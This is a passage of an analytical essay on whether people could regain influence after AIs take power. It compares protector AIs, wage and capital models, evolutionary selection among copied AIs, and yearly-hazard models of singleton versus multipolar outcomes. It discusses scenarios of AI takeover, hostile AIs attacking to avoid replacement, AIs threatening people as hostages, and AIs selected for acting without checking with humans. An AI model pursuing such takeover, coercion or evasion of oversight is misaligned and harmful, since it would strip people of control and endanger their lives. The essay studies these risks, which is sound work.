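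A protector also has to defend people, who cannot be restored from a backup as an AI might be. It may also have less power than its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", meaning that the extra constraints on an aligned AI make it less capable. Suppose that protectors together need 20 per cent of all power, but each is only half as powerful as any other AI. They would then have to make up at least a third of the AIs. With ten AIs, people would need four protectors instead of two, and the chance of getting them would fall from 26 per cent to about 1 per cent.

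A protector under human direction might also lack permission to act. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that an AI that obeys its owners would have to stay within the law, because its owners would be liable for its actions. It might therefore be unable to break into a hostile AI's computers in time, especially if they were in another country. Governments could give it emergency powers in advance. The problem also applies mainly before a takeover, since the owners would have little reason to fear human courts that had lost their power.

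A hostile AI might attack too soon for reasons other than rivalry. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model expecting its makers to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. A hostile AI could also overestimate its own strength. Protectors could probably defeat some of these early attackers even if they would lose to later ones.

### Paying for people's safety

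People might need far fewer protectors among the AIs if the AIs settled their differences by trade instead of force. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers partial agreement about values, together with trade or compromise, the most likely route to a very good future. A protector could trade with AIs that were indifferent to people to secure people's safety.

The compensation needed might be very small. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than one billionth of an AI's resources. A protector with even 1 per cent of the world's power could easily compensate the others. In that case a single protector would be enough, and ten independent AIs would give people the 65 per cent chance.

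But an AI that cared about people only very slightly might choose an option that used fewer resources. According to Redwood Research, it would take less to keep people alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans, and less still to scan their brains and run them as software. People in a shelter would survive, but they would have no land or factories and almost no chance of regaining influence. An AI might also prefer people to live and still give them nothing, if it always valued some other use of the resources more.

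A willingness to trade could also make an AI a bad protector. Suppose an AI wants as many happy people as possible to exist, and another AI offers it enough resources in space to create 80 billion people if it gives up the Earth and the roughly 8 billion people living there. Accepting would serve a value that many humans hold, but it would be a disaster for everyone alive. People would be safe with such an AI only if it cared about them in particular. An AI that obeyed a government might refuse to trade away that government's citizens but agree to trade away everyone else.

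Even a protector that rejected all such offers might not return any power to people. It might think they would govern themselves badly, or that giving them a say would break its agreements with other AIs. The 10 per cent in the thought experiment is the chance that an AI shares humanity's values, but the chance that it would both protect people and let them overrule it could be much lower.

### Bystanders

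Even many protectors might fail to keep people from dying as bystanders in a war between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such conflict is likely enough, people might be safer taking the one-time gamble on a single AI.

The more protectors people need, the less likely a deadly conflict between AIs has to be for a single AI to be safer than many. If one protector among ten AIs is enough, conflict would have to kill people in about 85 per cent of the worlds that contain a protector. If people need two of the ten, the figure is about 62 per cent of the worlds that contain at least two. These thresholds are high for one war, but they are less reassuring if the AIs remain hostile to each other for centuries. If people need ten protectors among fifty AIs, the single AI is already safer without any war.

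Protectors could also start the war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines an aligned AI as one that acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or group it serves. It warns that capable AIs could still cause disaster together even if they are all aligned in this sense and have very similar goals. Two AIs that both want people to live might fight because each believes the other is about to attack, and people could be bystanders in that war.

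### Enemies

Adding value systems also makes it more likely that one AI will want to harm people rather than merely being indifferent to them, perhaps because it serves a vengeful or sadistic owner or because its training went wrong in an unusual way. If keeping people alive takes an AI very few resources, killing them may also take a strong AI few resources, so slight hostility could matter as much as slight kindness.

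Suppose each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being a protector and a 1 per cent chance of being an enemy, and none is both. The chance of at least one enemy is nearly 10 per cent with ten AIs and about 63 per cent with a hundred. If one protector is enough to save people, but one enemy is enough to destroy them however many protectors there are, people need at least one protector and no enemies. The chance of that is 10 per cent with one AI and 59 per cent with ten. It peaks at about 73 per cent with 23 AIs and falls to 37 per cent with a hundred.

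The assumption that one enemy always wins is pessimistic. If protectors could reliably stop enemies, a larger population of AIs would be less dangerous. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* nevertheless concludes that humanity could survive multiple obedient superintelligent AIs only if there were few of them, such as a handful controlled by a few governments. The risk it describes remains even if alignment works perfectly, because an obedient AI would also carry out an order to kill.

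Having a protector could give other AIs a reason to threaten people. If no powerful AI cared about people, nobody could gain anything by holding them hostage. Once one AI cared, a rival could threaten to poison people's water unless the protector handed over territory. The protector could refuse every such demand, but the rival might not expect it to, and might carry out the threat to make later threats more credible.

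### Protectors after a loss

All of these odds apply before anyone knows whether people will keep their influence. Recovery begins after people have lost it, and the loss is evidence that they had no protector or only an ineffective one. Suppose that people always lose their influence without a protector, and that having at least one prevents the loss half the time. The chance that ten independent AIs include a protector is 65 per cent before the loss and about 48 per cent after it. For a single AI, or ten that succeed or fail together, the chance falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

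Independent AIs therefore still leave people better placed than a single AI does, but some of the advantage comes from preventing people's loss of influence rather than reversing it. If a protector always prevented the loss, people who had lost their influence would have no protector, however many AIs there were. Any protector that remained after a loss would have failed to prevent it or chosen not to. One that was too weak at the time could help people recover if it had since grown stronger, but one that allowed the loss because it thought people were better off without power would first have to change its mind.

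## Economic and evolutionary models of competition between copied AIs

A count of people's protectors at one moment doesn't show how competition will affect those protectors later. An AI is software, so its owner can copy it. Economists have studied how cheap copying would affect wages and wealth, and other writers have asked which kinds of AI would end up with the most copies. Both questions matter for recovery, because people without income or property have little to bargain with, and an AI that would have given power back may lose out to one that wouldn't.

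### When workers can be copied

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that higher wages let more children survive, and that those children then compete for work and push wages back down to subsistence. Industrial countries escaped this because their output grew faster than their populations. That was possible partly because raising a worker takes about 20 years, whereas copying a program might take minutes.

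In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered uploads, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains. He expected them to multiply quickly and wages to fall, even as total wealth rose. The same reasoning applies to any AI that can do a person's job.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to keep two good workers competing for the job. Suppose the hardware for an AI accountant costs $2,000 a year and keeping its training up to date costs $1 million a year. With 10,000 copies, training adds $100 per copy. If accountants earn $50,000, anyone who runs one more copy makes almost $48,000 a year from it, so owners keep adding copies until the wage is close to $2,100, which is too little for a human accountant who needs $15,000 a year for food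 and rent.

This requires competing sellers. A single owner of all the AI accountants would lose money by flooding the market and could limit their number. But a singleton that used its own AIs for everything would have no reason to hire people either, so a unipolar outcome would not protect people's wages.

Copies of the same AI could also act as a guild if each regarded the others as itself. In the blog post *Help peer*, Goedecke doubts that AI companies are moving toward this, because they build each copy to pursue its own task. He also thinks a shared identity would be easy to exploit, since an outsider could pose as another copy.

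Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a model in which wages might rise before they fall. At first, computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, which makes people's other work more valuable. Later, computers do most jobs, and wages can start to fall. Shortly before losing their bargaining power, people might therefore be earning more than ever and have little reason to demand safeguards.

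Wages could keep falling below the level people need to survive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares human workers to horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, because engines replaced their labor and many owners sold them for meat. Horses owned nothing and could not vote, so the comparison best fits people who have only their wages.

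A person could live on $2,100 a year if AIs made food and housing cheap enough. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs might bid up the price of land and energy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* bases its argument on scarce resources like these. If production needs something that investment cannot quickly expand, each extra worker adds less output than the last, so adding a large number of AI workers would push wages down, possibly below what a person needs to live.

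### What the wage models assume

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. As it rises, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Investment in new machines raises wages by making workers in those tasks more productive. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is faster.

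Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks that are too hard for machines. But if there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. Output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual, but wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that in the 20-year scenario wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete.

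Workers lose ground and then regain it in only one of the scenarios. In that scenario, AI quickly takes over a large group of jobs but leaves many harder tasks for people. Wages collapse, then recover once investment has caught up and labour is scarce again. The recovery depends entirely on there still being some work that machines can't do.

A society could create the same scarcity by reserving some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also help workers, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output. That loss would be harder to bear in a multipolar world, where a country that protected its workers would fall further behind its rivals every year.

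Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the total supply of computing will grow without limit. He distinguishes work that is essential to continued growth, such as producing energy, from work that is not, such as live performance. In his model, machines eventually do every type of essential work, though people may work alongside them. Some non-essential work may be left entirely to people. In either case, a wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, because otherwise the employer would use the computing instead. Output keeps growing along with computing, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

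He cites estimates that a human brain may perform between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers together about 10²¹. If replacing one worker takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, today's computers could replace only 1,000 workers. If total computing power reached 10³⁰, a billion times today's level, the wages of 8 billion workers would be at most 0.8 per cent of all income. Reaching that level would take about 30 years if computing power doubled every year.

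A shrinking share does not have to mean lower pay. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because otherwise some of them could move to a zone without AI and be better off producing what they did before. But they would have to outbid the AIs for the land and energy they needed. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when such resources are scarce. He expects the effect to be limited, because AI would also help to expand the supply and because people own the land. This would not help people who have already lost their land, and workers in the zone would also need someone to keep the AIs out.

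In *Discussion*, their published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and going from there to full automation could still hurt workers. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work was worth. This last objection is the most damaging for people who have lost their influence, because Restrepo's result depends on a competitive market that they could not enforce.

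Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing will keep growing so fast. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. If computing grew more slowly, the economy would need people for longer.

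Workers' ability to resist also depends on how the change arrives. According to Restrepo, wages would adjust gradually if computing were scarce. If computing were plentiful and new abilities arrived one at a time, each would cause a sudden loss for one group of workers while others still earned a premium. Workers would then have trouble acting together, and by the time they all had the same grievance, a strike would be useless. Restrepo points out that if half of all people stopped working, today's economy would collapse, but the economy in his model would hardly change.

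### Living on capital

People could also live on what they own. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think this was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers became plentiful, the return on owning them fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the extra hammers, the return no longer has to fall. Nearly all income then goes to owners, and the world gradually comes to belong to those who started rich and saved the most.

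Many people would start with almost nothing. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent own no shares. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which contributes nothing to making robots. The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the coefficient might be 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

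A family that squanders its fortune today can go back to work. Trammell and Patel point out that if people could no longer earn wages, neither the spender nor the heirs could ever recover. If AIs could own property, humanity as a whole might also be unable to recover from squandering its wealth.

Suppose that people and AIs each own half of the world's capital and earn 20 per cent a year on it. The AIs reinvest all their income, but people spend half of theirs. The AIs' capital then grows by 20 per cent a year and people's by 10 per cent. If growth compounds continuously, people's share of the capital after *t* years is 1/(1 + e^(0.1*t*)).

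| Years | People's share of all capital | People's capital compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | the same |
| 10 | 27% | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 12% | 7.4 times |
| 30 | 4.7% | 20 times |
| 50 | 0.7% | 148 times |
| 100 | 0.005% | 22,000 times |

If both sides' earnings compounded annually instead, people's share after 30 years would be about 7 per cent, but they would still become far richer while owning a shrinking share of the world.

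People also could not regain their earlier share by saving. If they stopped spending completely after 30 years, their capital would grow by 20 per cent a year, like the AIs', and their share would stay at 4.7 per cent. It could rise again only if the AIs began to spend. A singleton might do so, because it would have no rivals. Among many competing AIs, any that spent freely would accumulate capital more slowly than those that didn't, so the AIs whose spending could raise people's share would own less and less of the total.

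Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that capital owners' share of income could rise a long way without reaching 100 per cent. Unless machines can replace people perfectly in every task, the share reaches 100 per cent only if capital keeps growing without limit. Owners will keep investing only while the return covers the machines' loss of value and leaves enough to make saving worthwhile, and Albrecht puts that remainder at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Rapid progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If a robot earns 40 per cent of its price in a year but loses 35 per cent of its value, the owner keeps 5 per cent, and a slightly lower return might end investment. Owners' share might then settle at 60 or 70 per cent, in which case the economy would still need human work and people could still strike.

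Albrecht's limit depends on how patient savers are, and he has human households in mind. An AI that wanted resources for the distant future might keep investing at returns too low for any person to accept. The limit would then be much higher, especially if the most patient AIs outgrew the others.

All of this assumes that people keep legal title to what they own. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that the writer Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume that AI will do everything but property law won't change. If he is right, people's share would depend on what they could defend, and the table would be far too optimistic.

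### Living on transfers

People with neither wages nor capital would need someone to support them. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They recommend a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich.

Even a low tax could have a large effect. In the example above, suppose that a government moved 1 per cent of the AIs' capital to people each year and people kept it invested. Their share would never fall below 10 per cent. In general, people's share settles at the tax rate divided by the gap in growth rates, so a 2 per cent tax would hold it at 20 per cent. If the share had already fallen below that level, introducing the tax would raise it again. Such a tax is therefore one of the few economic ways for people to regain what they had lost, provided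 that someone could make the AIs pay.

Rivalry between countries makes such a tax difficult because owners can avoid it by putting new investment elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the investor would take around a decade to have twice as much in the other country, but at 100 per cent it would take a year. Robot factories could be built almost anywhere, since they would not need local workers. The country that attracted them might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. A world government could tax everyone if it chose to. This is a reason to think that, among outcomes where people still direct the AIs, a unipolar world could reverse a loss of income more easily.

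Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers while their work still mattered, because it would leave them with fewer machines. A tax would do less harm once workers were unnecessary, but by then they would have lost the power to demand it.

People who depend on transfers would also be in a weaker position than people who own capital, because the payer can end a transfer simply by not paying, while someone would have to seize an owner's capital to ruin that owner.

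### Which AIs multiply

Competition could also change what the AIs are like. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. A village that disliked the result could hardly go back to foraging, because neighbouring farmers would have outnumbered it.

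In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the same logic applies to any systems that compete and vary. He expects the most successful AIs to be those that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps build a more intelligent successor that people understand less well.

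Selection could work quickly. Suppose that one AI in 1,000 acts without checking with people first, and that this saves enough time for its owner to make 10 per cent more copies of it in each round. Such AIs would be about half of the population after 73 rounds, or about 17 months if a round took a week. This could happen without any AI changing its goals or wanting power.

Bostrom raises similar worries in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He sees no firm reason to think evolutionary pressure always leads to good outcomes. Assadi describes an extreme case of Bostrom's in which digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them compete. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent such outcomes by deliberately changing which traits succeed. This is an advantage of a unipolar outcome, but people would regain influence only if the singleton chose to favour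 traits that gave them some.

A good objection to comparing AI competition with evolution in the wild is that people breed AIs. This makes AIs more like dogs, which did well by pleasing their owners, than like wolves, which had to survive on their own. Companies decide which AIs to train, copy and delete, and customers can abandon an AI that ignores their wishes, so selection could make AIs more obedient. Competition and variation therefore produce selfish AIs only if something other than usefulness to people determines which AIs get copied.

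However, breeders can only select for what they notice, and customers might prefer a flattering AI to an honest one. Competition also limits breeders' choices, since a farmer who keeps slow-growing chickens may go bankrupt. And once people have lost their influence, the AIs in charge, or the few people who command them, would decide which AIs to copy, and they would probably favour loyalty to themselves. So the objection is a better reason to expect that people will keep control than to think they could regain it.

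Selection might also do less harm to good values if groups can delay acting on them. Assadi cites Carl Shulman's argument that groups whose values put them at a disadvantage could compete as hard as anyone at first and act on those values once they were safe. An AI that wanted to protect people and one that wanted only more copies of itself might initially build the same factories, much as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts. The protective AI would fall behind only because it had to keep people alive and leave them some land in the meantime.

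If that slowed its growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, a protector that began as strong as its rival would still have 47.5 per cent of their combined power after a century, and 27 per cent after 1,000 years. The protector can keep its values without falling far behind if the race ends soon enough, for instance because defence becomes much easier than attack. Assadi gives the example of the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea.

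Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or strong defence could prevent an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least the chance of that happening. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 70 per cent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50 per cent chance of no strong defence if both are absent. Multiplying these gives at least a 24.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future.

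Assadi does not defend any particular figures. He concludes that we can be very confident of avoiding this future only if we are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. But fairly high confidence in each condition can be enough to make the minimum probability of this future small. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding even when the earlier ones had failed, the minimum would be under 1 per cent. The true probability could still be much higher, because a world government might allow the harmful competition to continue.

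Countries today often do things that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. Assadi warns that they may not always be free to do so. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every inefficient practice. If growth and invention eventually stopped, competition would have much longer to eliminate those practices.

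A future shaped by evolutionary competition could be hard to reverse for two reasons. The winning practices might persist because nothing new arises to replace them. Competition might also change what the decision-makers want, so that they would not restore the old world even if they later gained the power to. For example, AIs that protect people might have descendants that don't care about people. A multipolar world could therefore change a great deal without giving people a way back.

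### A small share and a lost one

After 30 years in the capital example, people own less than 5 per cent of the world but are 20 times as rich as at the start. A post on Econlib reports that its author and Hanson agreed on a similar picture, in which people live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to keep running. Like Hanson's retirees, these people could be comfortable without a say in large decisions. Whether they could regain that say depends on which assets make up their share.

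Trammell and Patel suggest that real power can come from being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction". People would lose the first kind once machines could do all the work, but they might keep the second. Trammell and Patel hope people could keep enough of the second kind to demand a say in how laws are written, but not enough to destroy the world.

Assadi makes a similar point about countries. A coalition with 5 per cent of the world's output might have considerable leverage over the rest if it had nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more than a twentieth of the South's influence. People with 4.7 per cent of the world's capital might have similar leverage over AIs if their share included weapons that the AIs could not disable, but they would have much less if it consisted of houses and shares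 in robot factories.

Rivalry between AIs could make people's threat to damage one of them more effective, since a damaged AI would be weaker against its rivals. But those rivals might provoke people into attacking it for the same reason, and many people could die in the retaliation.

A deterrent is also better for protecting what its holder has than for regaining what it has lost. North Korea's weapons protect its government but have not won it control of the South. People would have the most leverage to trade their own deterrent for a lasting share in decisions during the first decade or two, while the AIs' economy was only a few times the size of theirs. After a century it would be 22,000 times as large, and the AIs would probably have the resources to build defences against anything people had.

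## Risk models: one permanent loss against repeated danger

People who had lost their influence to rival AIs might wait decades for a chance to regain it, and they would face new dangers each year. A singleton would probably protect them from many of those dangers, but it would also give them fewer chances to regain influence. A simple model can be used to compare the two situations, with illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

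Suppose that people in a multipolar world have a chance *r* each year of regaining their influence. They also face a yearly chance *u* that the loss becomes permanent, for instance because one AI defeats the others and becomes a singleton, and a yearly chance *h* of a catastrophe that ends humanity. Whichever event happens first is final. If the three rates never change, the chance that recovery comes first is *r*/(*r* + *u* + *h*).

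If *r* is 1 per cent, *u* is 2 per cent and *h* is 0.5 per cent, people have about a 29 per cent chance of recovery, a 57 per cent chance of permanent exclusion and a 14 per cent chance of catastrophe. On average, one of the three happens after about 29 years.

The chance of recovery depends only on the relative sizes of the three rates. If all three were ten times as high, the chance would still be 29 per cent, but the wait would average only three years. A calmer multipolar world is therefore not necessarily more recoverable. If wars between AIs cause all three events, fewer wars would delay recovery and disaster equally.

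The model treats exclusion as permanent, which may be too pessimistic because people might still escape from a new singleton. If every exclusion took the form of a new singleton and people had a 13 per cent chance of escaping each time, their total chance of recovery would rise from 29 to 36 per cent.

### Constant and fading chances

Now suppose that a singleton already rules. Each year there is a 0.01 per cent chance that people regain their influence and a 0.001 per cent chance of catastrophe. By the same formula, people have a 91 per cent chance of eventual recovery, far better than in the multipolar example. But the average wait is about 9,000 years, and their chance of recovering within the first century is only 1 per cent. That chance would take about 3,400 years to reach the multipolar world's 29 per cent.

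A constant chance of reversal is also hard to reconcile with the arguments for lock-in. If a ruler uses each period of security to obtain a longer one, as in MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, the yearly chance of recovery should fall over time. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years. The chance that people ever recover is then only about 13 per cent, and more than half of that chance falls in the first decade. People who had not recovered after 30 years would have less than a 2 per cent chance of ever doing so.

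People's chances of recovery could also fade in a multipolar world. The AIs might outgrow people economically, settle their disputes or become so good at defence that none of them would need human help. The table shows how much this matters.

| World | Recovery within a century | Recovery ever |
|---|---|---|
| Multipolar, all rates constant | 28% | 29% |
| Multipolar, only the recovery rate halves every ten years | 10% | 10% |
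| Multipolar, all three rates halve every ten years | 11% | 11% |
| Singleton, recovery rate constant at 0.01% | 1% | 91% |
| Singleton, recovery rate starts at 1% and halves every ten years | 13% | 13% |

The multipolar world does better than the fading singleton if rivalry keeps producing openings for people. If its openings fade as fast as the singleton's, it does slightly worse, because people still face exclusion and catastrophe while they wait. If the rates of openings, exclusion and catastrophe all fade, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the three ever happens. In that case, people would survive indefinitely among rival AIs without regaining any influence, much as they might under defence dominance.

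Multipolar outcomes would therefore be more recoverable only if the opportunities that rivalry gave people soon after a takeover lasted longer than they would under a singleton, or were much more frequent at the start.

### When one AI can defeat the rest

The rate *u* depends partly on how easily one AI could eliminate its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this in their Lag-Attack-Defence model. In its simplest form, one AI begins developing before another and tries to disable it permanently. The lag is the leader's head start. Attack time is how long the leader takes to plan and carry out an attack once it is capable of one, and defence time is how long its rival takes to prepare. The leader becomes a singleton if

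attack time < lag + defence time.

Each AI also needs time to grow from its creation to the point where it can attack or defend. The model assumes that this takes equally long for both, so it cancels out. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the pattern of growth matters. In his example, an AI takes nine months to start driving its own improvement, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have a superintelligence three months before its rival's AI started driving its own improvement. In the simple Lag-Attack-Defence model, that gap would not help the leader against a rival that had finished its defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the pattern of growth would matter if the chance of winning depended on relative strength, which seems more realistic.

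In one of their numerical cases, the average lag is 15, the average attack time is 30 and the average defence time is 3. If the unit is a day, the rival's defence is ready on day 18 and the leader's attack on day 30. Allowing for some uncertainty in each figure, they calculate a 0.3 per cent chance of a singleton. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the attack took 15 days and nothing else changed, the chance would be about 75 per cent.

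Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than defences and less time than the lag. In their simple model, either condition is enough for the leader to win. The model therefore makes a singleton look likely, even though they think multipolar outcomes are safer.

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values total victory at 100 points, living alongside its rival at 40 and a failed attack at 30. It should attack if its chance of success is above about 14 per cent. If retaliation reduced the value of a failed attack to −100 points, it would need a 70 per cent chance. An AI with limited ambitions would also have less reason to attack. If it valued total victory at only 50 points and a failed attack still at 30, it would need a 50 per cent chance.

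### More rivals and less certainty

Adding rivals makes a singleton less likely, because an attacker has to defeat all of them and divide its resources between the attacks. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance against each rival, its chance of defeating five would be 33 per cent, and its chance of defeating ten would be 11 per cent. Each AI would also face more potential attackers, which is a reason to spend its effort on defence. Having more developers also tends to shorten the lag.

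It also helps if the AIs don't know which of them is ahead. Suppose an AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it is ahead and a 10 per cent chance if it is behind. If it thinks both are equally likely, it would estimate its overall chance at 45 per cent. A stronger rival may also already be preparing to attack, and an AI that neglected its defence could then be destroyed.

In Fearon's account of war, uncertainty can instead make war more likely by preventing a bargain. The Lag-Attack-Defence model leaves out bargaining because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a leader could be trusted to keep a deal. If AIs could make binding agreements, hiding their strength might cause the wars it is supposed to prevent. Whether secrecy lowers *u* therefore depends on whether the AIs can bargain.

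The model also covers only one contest, and it assumes that a completed defence stops every later attack. If that were true, *u* would be high at first and then drop close to zero. But a new weapon could make old defences useless and start another contest. If such a contest happened every ten years and each had an 18 per cent chance of producing a singleton, the risk would be roughly equivalent to a constant *u* of 2 per cent a year.

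Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not think their model fits a conflict between AIs and people. People have no equivalent of the lag between two AIs, and disempowering humanity would probably be more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. The model therefore gives little guidance about *r*.

### How repeated danger adds up

More rivals would also mean more possible wars. Suppose that each pair of AIs has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of starting a war that kills everyone. Three AIs form three pairs, so the total chance is about 0.03 per cent a year. Ten AIs form 45 pairs and face about a 0.45 per cent chance, while 20 AIs form 190 pairs and face about 1.9 per cent. Alliances could make wars rarer or draw more AIs into each one, but if the risk per pair stayed the same, adding AIs would increase the chance of catastrophe even though it made a singleton less likely.

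A hazard of 0.5 per cent a year adds up to a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century and 92 per cent over five centuries. In the first example, only 14 per cent of cases ended in catastrophe because recovery or exclusion usually came first. But recovery would not necessarily end the danger. If people regained a share of power and the yearly hazard stayed at 0.5 per cent, they would face about an even chance of catastrophe within 139 years.

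A one-time gamble on a single AI could be safer than repeated danger in a multipolar world. A 30 per cent risk of extinction, taken once, is equal to about 71 years of a constant 0.5 per cent annual hazard. Someone who expected that hazard to last for centuries should prefer the one-time risk, if survival were all that mattered. But if the hazard halved every 50 years, the total risk would never exceed about 30 per cent, which is no worse than the gamble. This argument for a singleton therefore assumes that the danger persists, while the argument for a multipolar world assumes that people will continue to have opportunities to recover.

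### Dangerous inventions and arms races

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a reason to think the danger might persist or grow. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

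He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing terrible things, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He leaves open whether this is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

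One kind of vulnerability arises if mass destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost nobody wanted to use one, the few who did might destroy hundreds of cities. A world run by a dozen AIs might be less exposed to this danger than the present one, because each AI could closely watch everyone in its territory, but the same surveillance would make it harder for people to organise a recovery.

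Close surveillance at home would not stop the AIs from attacking each other. A second kind of vulnerability arises if powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive weapons. Many Cold War strategists thought the superpowers became more secure by the mid-1960s because each could retaliate after a surprise attack, especially with missiles on submarines that were very hard to find. Before then, American war plans had leaned more towards striking first in a crisis. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first might then have survived, so fear alone could have caused a war.

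Rival AIs could face this problem whenever an invention threatened their ability to retaliate. They might also have more to gain from conquest than modern states do. Some scholars think war became rarer partly because conquest stopped being profitable in industrial economies. Bostrom suggests that automated manufacturing could make physical resources more valuable and bring back the economic motive for conquest.

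An arms race can also lead to an accident. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. The scientists would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Calculations about new weapons can be badly wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15.

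Competing AIs might take similar risks with new weapons or with successors they did not fully understand. They might calculate better than people do, but they would still have a reason to accept a known risk to stay ahead. Better calculation might even make the risk easier to justify, if each AI could show that falling behind was more dangerous.

These dangers don't translate directly into *h*. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade. People could survive that, and a war that damaged the AIs more than it damaged people might even help people recover. He also says vulnerabilities can open and close, since a later invention may protect against an earlier one. The hazard could therefore vary from decade to decade. It would be permanent only if no protection were possible and the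 dangerous technology were never lost.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, very effective policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise. The other two would reduce the danger by concentrating power, which could make it more likely that people who had already lost their influence would never regain it. In the first example, removing *h* would raise the chance of recovery from 29 to only 33 per cent. If the measures that removed it also raised *u* from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the chance of recovery would return to 29 per cent, although people would be more likely to survive.

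### Deterrence by sabotage

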